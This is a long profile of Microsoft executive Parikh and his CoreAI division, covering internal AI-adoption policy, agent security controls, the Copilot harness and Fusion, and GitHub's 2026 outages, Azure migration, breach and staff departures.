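Parikh wants Microsoft's engineers to work the way he advises customers to work. He told Runtime that people who still do things the old way, or use AI only to complete lines of code, risk being left behind. He also wants small teams with many skills and a lot of freedom. He says that as an organization grows, each round of trying something and learning from it takes longer, and that a leader's job is to shorten it.

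Some tools start inside the company. Microsoft engineers built SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent to help keep large services running. Other teams in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, adopted it, and the company then prepared it for sale. Using tools internally first is a sensible way to find faults early, although Microsoft's engineers are not typical customers.

A 2025 memo in Microsoft's developer division said that using AI was no longer optional and should inform performance reviews. Business Insider reported the memo that June, according to Vibes' *Speed at all costs* (2026), a research page that the AI model Claude compiled. The division had been part of CoreAI since January 2025 and reported to Parikh, but it is not clear whether he ordered or approved the policy.

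In November 2026, Microsoft workers published an open letter against what they called a "speed-at-all-costs" AI policy. They wrote that enforced adoption was making "our morale, work, and products worse", Kerr (2026) reported in *Joyless and demoralizing*. According to Kanchwala's *Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising*, the letter came from current and former employees and drew attention after Microsoft offered voluntary buyouts to about 60,000 people.

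The complaint is about the whole company, so it would be unfair to blame Parikh for all of it. It concerns him because CoreAI makes the company's main coding tools and Nadella had put him in charge of developer productivity everywhere. The letter is evidence that some employees object strongly, but not of how many do or whether the products are worse. Its objection to enforcement is reasonable. A review that counts how much an engineer uses AI rewards use, whereas Parikh asked in 2025 whether people were being useful.

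Nadella evidently thinks the push is unfinished. In December 2026 he said not every team had "got the memo" on AI, according to *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company* (Arshad, 2026).

### Security, identity and human checks

Parikh had just run a security firm, and his statements about trust are mostly about standard corporate security controls. He told Runtime that Microsoft's internal security guidelines are "non-negotiable". Teams can experiment with many tools, including other companies', but anything that reaches customers or production has to pass strict tests. He said that if he gave Copilot a routine task, he would read the code and make sure it was correct, tested and secure before releasing it.

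He described several layers of protection for customers to Analyse Podcast. Each agent deployed in Foundry automatically gets its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing sign-ins and access. Without one, an agent would have to use an employee's login, so the company's records would show the employee opening files that the agent had opened, and blocking the agent would also lock out the employee. An agent's requests for data first go through checks in another system, Purview. Foundry also has a red-teaming agent, which attacks a customer's application before release and scores how easily the application goes wrong.

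These controls deal with different failures. Identity and data checks limit what an agent can reach and make its actions traceable, but an agent with every permission it needs can still do the job badly. Red teaming can catch bad behavior if the attacker thinks of the right attack. Customers depend on monitoring and on people to catch other failures. In November 2026, Microsoft added a preview feature to Foundry that lets experts rate and comment on the record of an agent's steps, and customers can use those ratings to improve the agent, according to *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026).

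In neither interview does Parikh discuss catastrophic risk or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

### The Copilot agent system of October 2026

On 28 October 2026, at GitHub's annual conference, Parikh's division released what Microsoft calls the Copilot harness, the system that runs Copilot's agents, as part of Foundry. Hollan (2026) explained in *Introducing the Microsoft Copilot harness in Foundry Agent Service* that a model can reason about a task, but finishing it also takes context, tools, a place to run code, controls and a loop that ties them together.

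In such a loop, the model chooses a step, such as running a program's tests, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. The model uses that result to choose the next step, and the loop continues until the work is done or a person intervenes. Customers can now build their own agents on the harness behind Copilot. This follows Nadella's request in January 2025 that Copilot and the platform develop together, and it is the clearest case of a plan in the memos becoming a product.

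GitHub launched Copilot Fusion on the same day. Instead of choosing a model, a developer lets Fusion decide which model, or mix of models, should handle each part of a task. This is much the same as Parikh's advice to startups a year earlier. Fusion grew out of a research preview, HydraFusion, which had three ways of working according to a September release note from GitHub (2026):

- **Single:** one model does the whole task.
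- **Cascade:** a cheaper model writes a draft, and a quality check either accepts it or passes the task to a stronger model.
- **Critique:** one model writes a draft, a model from a different family reviews it without being able to change it, and the first model revises once.

A cascade saves money when the cheap model is often good enough. For example, if a draft costs $1, the strong model costs $10 and the check accepts 60% of drafts, the average task costs $5. If the check is too lenient, bad code gets through, and if it is too strict, the customer pays for both models most of the time. The critique method uses a second family of models, presumably because related models tend to make the same mistakes.

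Unlike the Singapore Airlines story, the Fusion claim can be checked against a test by an outside firm, Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models. It found that Fusion at its highest setting cost an average of $5.59 per task. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting, cost $11.42 and scored two points higher, according to *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance* (Franzen, 2026). Parikh's claim of nearly the same score at half the cost is therefore accurate. He also wrote that Fusion took 40% less time per task, according to *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026).

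Nadella said Fusion costs "up to 77%" less. That must be a best case, since the saving in the Artificial Analysis comparison was 51%. Half the price for a slightly lower score is still a good bargain for most programming work, if a company's code is reasonably similar to the benchmark tasks.

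## GitHub under Parikh: service data and press reports

In August 2025 Thomas Dohmke, GitHub's chief executive, announced that he was leaving to start a company. In a farewell note that GitHub published, he told staff that GitHub and its leaders would continue as part of CoreAI and that he would stay until the end of the year to help with the transition. Microsoft did not replace him. Warren (2026) wrote in *GitHub faces a fight for its survival at Microsoft*, for The Verge, that GitHub's other leaders reported to CoreAI instead.

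Many press reports date GitHub's move into CoreAI to August. The Verge also reported the move as new, but added a correction on 11 August saying it was not. The change that month was that GitHub no longer had its own chief executive between its staff and Parikh's division.

That October, at its annual Universe conference, GitHub announced Agent HQ, a plan to let customers use and manage coding agents from several AI companies inside GitHub. Runtime thought the most interesting part was that GitHub would include other companies' agents. This was a sensible hedge, because developers who came to prefer a competitor's agent to Copilot would still store and review their code on GitHub. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) was less excited, and judged that the year's announcements improved GitHub's basic capabilities more than they extended the limits of what it could do.

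By May 2026 Microsoft had broken up much of GitHub's structure. According to Warren, Microsoft's sales organization now oversaw GitHub's revenue, and its developer division oversaw GitHub's product work.

### How agents overloaded GitHub

Programmers save their work on GitHub as commits, each of which records a set of changes. To add finished work to a shared program, they open a pull request, a proposed change submitted for review before it is merged. GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, can then run the program's tests.

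Vlad Fedorov, GitHub's chief technology officer, explained in an April post that one pull request can involve a dozen of GitHub's systems, including storage, search, permissions, notifications and databases (GitHub, 2026). If an agent opens a pull request and the tests fail, it may submit a correction and run the tests again, perhaps five times in an hour. Each round uses most of those systems, and the developer may have three agents running at once.

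Fedorov dated the surge in this kind of work to the second half of December 2025. By April, GitHub was handling up to 1.4 billion commits and 90 million merged pull requests a month. *Second major outage in the same month* reported 2.9 billion commits and 130 million merges for August. Commits had doubled while merges rose by less than half, so agents were probably saving their work in smaller pieces or producing more that nobody merged. Goodtech's *GitHub Universe 2026* (2026) reported 7.4 billion commits a month by October, more than five times the April figure.

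Commits may not have grown as sharply as one press comparison suggests. The Register's *Holy Git! Microsoft code-sharing site suffers downtime, despite move to Azure* compared the 1.4 billion commits a month with a reported 1 billion in all of 2025, which would be a seventeenfold rise in the monthly rate. According to Constantin, GitHub says developers pushed code 17.9 billion times in 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A push normally delivers at least one commit, so if the two earlier years together came anywhere near 17.9 billion pushes, the 1 billion figure must count something narrower.

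GitHub started work in October 2025 on increasing its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, its engineers had concluded that they needed to design for 30 times the existing scale.

### Old connections between systems

In March 2026 GitHub blamed its recent failures on rapid growth, connections between its systems that let a local fault spread, and its inability to turn away excess requests from misbehaving programs. The increased traffic would have done less damage if the systems had been better separated.

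These combined in the failure of 9 February. GitHub kept each user's settings for AI models in the same group of databases that handled sign-in. This was simple when there were few models and the settings took up a few bytes per user, but they had since grown to kilobytes. On Saturday 7 February engineers released a new model and, to get it to customers quickly, made temporary copies of the settings expire after 2 hours instead of 12. The databases therefore had to handle far more updates. New versions of two popular applications were also accidentally making more than ten times as many requests to read data.

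Nothing went wrong over the weekend, when traffic was low. On Monday, the databases were hit at the same time by the normal traffic peak, requests from the newly updated applications and another model release. This disrupted every service that needed to identify users. Engineers soon found the change to the expiry time, but they took much longer to work out why read requests kept rising, and they had no precise way to block the excess.

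Agents did not cause all of GitHub's problems. On 23 April, a fault unrelated to overload made some merges undo earlier ones. The fault was in the merge queue, which combines approved pull requests in order, and it affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). No commits were lost, but the main versions of those programs were wrong, and GitHub could not safely repair all of them automatically. Fedorov blamed process failures.

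GitHub's monthly reports give a rough picture of the trend in incidents. GitHub (2025) counted three in August 2025, and its October report listed four. In 2026, GitHub's reports listed ten in April, nine in May, six in June, eight in July and five in August. Oleksy (2026) counted two in September in *GitHub availability report* and eight in October. The average from April to October 2026 was about seven a month, roughly twice the figures for August and October 2025.

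Part of the increase may come from fuller disclosure, because GitHub promised in April to post small incidents on its status page as well as large ones. The count also doesn't measure how long or serious the incidents were. August had only five incidents, but they lasted about 33 hours in total and included the year's most prominent outage.

### The outage of 17 August

Bishop (2026) reported in *GitHub outage disrupts developers worldwide in latest setback for Microsoft coding platform*, on the day of the outage, that the site had been down for more than three hours. Fedorov (2026), in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, later gave the full length as 7 hours and 47 minutes, 12 minutes longer than the figure in the monthly report. Both totals include a slow recovery after most of the site was working again.

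The failure began at 13:40 UTC with a record peak in traffic. A helper program that carries network traffic for one of GitHub's services reached its limit on simultaneous requests. GitHub's software should have started more copies of it, but the scaling rules were based only on the main service. Requests backed up in one data center until several of its load balancers, the machines that distribute incoming traffic, could not accept any more connections. Identity checks for users also went through those machines, so the failure spread to pull requests, Actions, Copilot and most of what developers use.

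Engineers moved some traffic to another data center, and at 16:36 they stopped the overloaded load-balancing programs, which brought most services back at once. Copilot did not recover until 21:02, more than four hours later. The newsletter Main Branch traced the delay to a bug in the Visual Studio Code editor, which, like Copilot, is a product of Parikh's CoreAI division. Each time the editor failed to get the digital pass it needed to use Copilot, it sent a burst of more requests. Traffic to that service rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000.

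Fedorov called this outage and an earlier one on 6 August "capacity failures at their core" and said growth did not excuse them. Alejandro Forero Cuervo, an engineer who had written about overload protection at Google, disagreed with the diagnosis in a comment that Tsai (2026) reproduced in *GitHub Outage*. He argued that no system has infinite capacity, so the real fault was that GitHub collapsed when demand exceeded its limits. In his view, it should have rejected the least important requests and made the programs sending them slow down.

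He is mostly right, and GitHub's engineers had said much the same in March. More machines would have prevented this failure, but a limit on repeated requests would have made it much shorter and would also help in the next one. GitHub plans to add both.

The Stack's *1 month, 5 outages* argued that everyday events set off all five of August's failures because GitHub was so close to its limits. This is true of three of them. For example, on 6 August a routine software update briefly took some machines out of service, and the rest could not handle the load. On 26 August a burst of activity overwhelmed a database during the daily peak. The other two failures started with outside suppliers. One supplier had a regional database failure, and the other had trouble running a single AI model, Kimi K3.

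GitHub's engineers had also admitted in March that they needed to rehearse switching between systems more rigorously. Parikh had insisted on such drills at Facebook, and later incidents at GitHub showed the need for them. On 20 August the first attempts to move Copilot's task records out of the failing database region did not work. According to Network Incidents' *GitHub outage, 5 Oct 2026, explained* (2026), a network fault at GitHub's cloud provider on 5 October left requests from an Actions service waiting until the service ran out of memory, and the healthy region that took over its jobs then struggled too. For about 90 minutes, most jobs on GitHub's own machines failed to start within five minutes.

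### The move to Azure

GitHub's long-term plan for solving its shortage of machines is to move from its own data centers to Microsoft's Azure cloud. In March, Azure served 12.5% of GitHub's traffic, and the company expected to reach 50% by July. After a failure on 21 May, engineers paused the move for about a month. In June, Azure's share of traffic from the monolith, the large central program that still runs much of the site, peaked at 45%. GitHub acknowledged that it had missed a target and set new targets of 70% of reads and 30% of writes on Azure, with all production traffic out of its own data centers by the end of 2026.

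By August, Azure was handling up to 64.3% of the monolith's reads and 54% of Git reads. (Git, on which GitHub is built, tracks changes to code.) These percentages cover different kinds of traffic, so they don't form a single series, but traffic was clearly moving to Azure.

Reads are easier to move than writes, because many copies of a database can answer a request to view a page, but usually only the primary copy accepts changes. Moving the primary means redirecting every change without losing any. GitHub ran its first primary database from Azure on 11 August and moved two more on 27 August. With four months left, it had barely started moving writes.

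Because of the delay, the Actions component behind the 6 August failure was still running entirely in GitHub's own data centers, which the company said contributed to the lack of capacity. Azure gives GitHub room to grow, but the October failure shows that GitHub must still withstand faults at its supplier.

GitHub had added more than 3 million processor cores by August, when Fedorov said it had installed as much hardware in its existing data centers as their power supply allowed. In October the company put the figure at 4 million, according to Goodtech. DeveloperZine's *月間70億件超のコミットを、GitHubは新しいGitアーキテクチャで支える* (2026) reported that GitHub also presented a new design for Git to handle large numbers of changes from agents. The success of this work would be measured by fewer and shorter failures, not by the number of cores added, and GitHub had eight incidents in October.

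Parikh inherited much of this, since the shared databases, the monolith and the crowded data centers all predate CoreAI. The surge in agents came four months after Dohmke's announcement, and few companies plan for even tenfold growth. But his division's first capacity target was too low by a factor of three, even though the division was unusually well placed to see the surge coming. It sold coding agents and had just invited other companies' agents onto GitHub, and Parikh was telling interviewers that developers would soon run several projects at once.

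### Stolen repositories

In May 2026 an attacker stole internal code from GitHub after an employee installed a malicious Visual Studio Code extension. The attacker claimed to have taken about 3,800 repositories, which GitHub said was broadly consistent with its own investigation. The company found no evidence that the attack had affected customers' repositories, but some of the internal ones contained customer information, including excerpts from support conversations, according to Gadget Hacks.

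This was a different kind of failure from the outages, and growth in traffic cannot explain it. It also exposed a weakness in a product Parikh was responsible for. Warren reported that Microsoft had previously removed extensions with hundreds of thousands of installations from the editor's marketplace after they infected users with cryptocurrency-mining software.

Two months earlier, researchers at Wiz, the company that had outcompeted Lacework, had warned GitHub of a critical flaw that could have given attackers access to millions of repositories. GitHub fixed it within six hours.

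### Departures and rivals

Warren reported that several senior people left in the spring of 2026. Julia Liuson, who had overseen GitHub's revenue, engineering and support after Dohmke's resignation, announced her departure after 34 years at Microsoft. Elizabeth Pemmerl, GitHub's chief revenue officer, resigned. Jared Palmer, who had joined as a senior vice president only the previous October, moved to Microsoft's Xbox division. At least 11 of the 30 employees listed at Entire, Dohmke's new company, had worked at GitHub.

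The reasons for these moves are harder to confirm than the moves themselves. Dohmke said he wanted to be a founder again, and people leave after 34 years for many reasons. Unnamed sources told Warren that Microsoft employees did not much like Parikh and that it was his decision not to appoint a new GitHub chief executive. Warren's article includes no reply from Microsoft to these claims. Another unnamed employee told him that there was "basically no more GitHub at all anymore". This is one employee's view in a large company, though the reorganization gives it some support.

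Many people blame the outages on these departures, saying that Microsoft drove away GitHub's best engineers and the service deteriorated. *GitHub reliability and scalability*, a blog post from August 2026, instead attributes the outages to AI traffic and too much free service. GitHub's incident reports fit the post's explanation better, since they describe in detail which systems ran out of capacity and why. The reports can hardly settle whether the departures contributed, because a company does not list missing engineers as the cause of an outage. Experienced staff might well have spotted some of these weaknesses earlier.

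Some customers have lost patience with GitHub. Mitchell Hashimoto, the developer of the Ghostty terminal program and a GitHub user for 18 years, announced in April that he was moving the project off the site. "I want it to be better, but I also want to code," he wrote.

In May, The Information reported that Parikh had privately warned colleagues in recent months that GitHub faced a critical threat. New competitors had overtaken it in AI coding, and the outages had annoyed big customers. Warren named Cursor, a code editor built around AI, and Anthropic's Claude Code as the competitors that concerned Parikh. He also reported that Microsoft had considered buying Cursor and was canceling many of its own Claude Code licenses so that its developers would help improve Copilot.

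The warning is second-hand, but it is plausible. It is also somewhat to Parikh's credit, since Copilot had an early lead and an executive who saw it disappearing should have said so. But the warning is somewhat at odds with his public interviews from the previous autumn, in which he mostly described customers' successes.

### Growth and the October conference

GitHub was still growing despite all this. Copilot had more than 20 million users when Dohmke resigned. It had 4.7 million paying subscribers in January 2026, according to Amplifying (2026). The Information reported that the AI boom had raised usage and revenue.

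Much of the growth in activity comes from machines, however. GitHub said in October that agents start 40% of pull requests. A tenfold rise in commits therefore does not mean ten times as many customers, and every extra commit costs GitHub money, whether or not somebody pays for it. GitHub briefly stopped accepting new Copilot subscriptions in 2026 to limit its costs, The Register reported, and then moved to charging by use. Customers who reach their limit now have to buy more credits or stop, whereas before they could carry on with a weaker model. The change annoyed many developers, but a flat price makes little sense when one customer's agents can do a thousand times as much work as another's.

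In *GitHub Universe 2026*, Parikh (2026) set out a vision of GitHub as "the most comprehensive, end-to-end software delivery system in the world". The main new product was Copilot Fusion. If customers see savings like those in the Artificial Analysis test, Fusion gives them a good reason to choose Copilot over Claude Code, especially now that they pay by usage.

GitHub also let its Enterprise customers use every Copilot feature without a separate subscription, paying only for credits. Another new feature, Copilot projects, runs agents in several repositories in parallel. Both changes should increase agent use, and therefore GitHub's traffic. In April, Fedorov had promised to put "availability first, then capacity, then new features". GitHub announced these features in a month with eight incidents.
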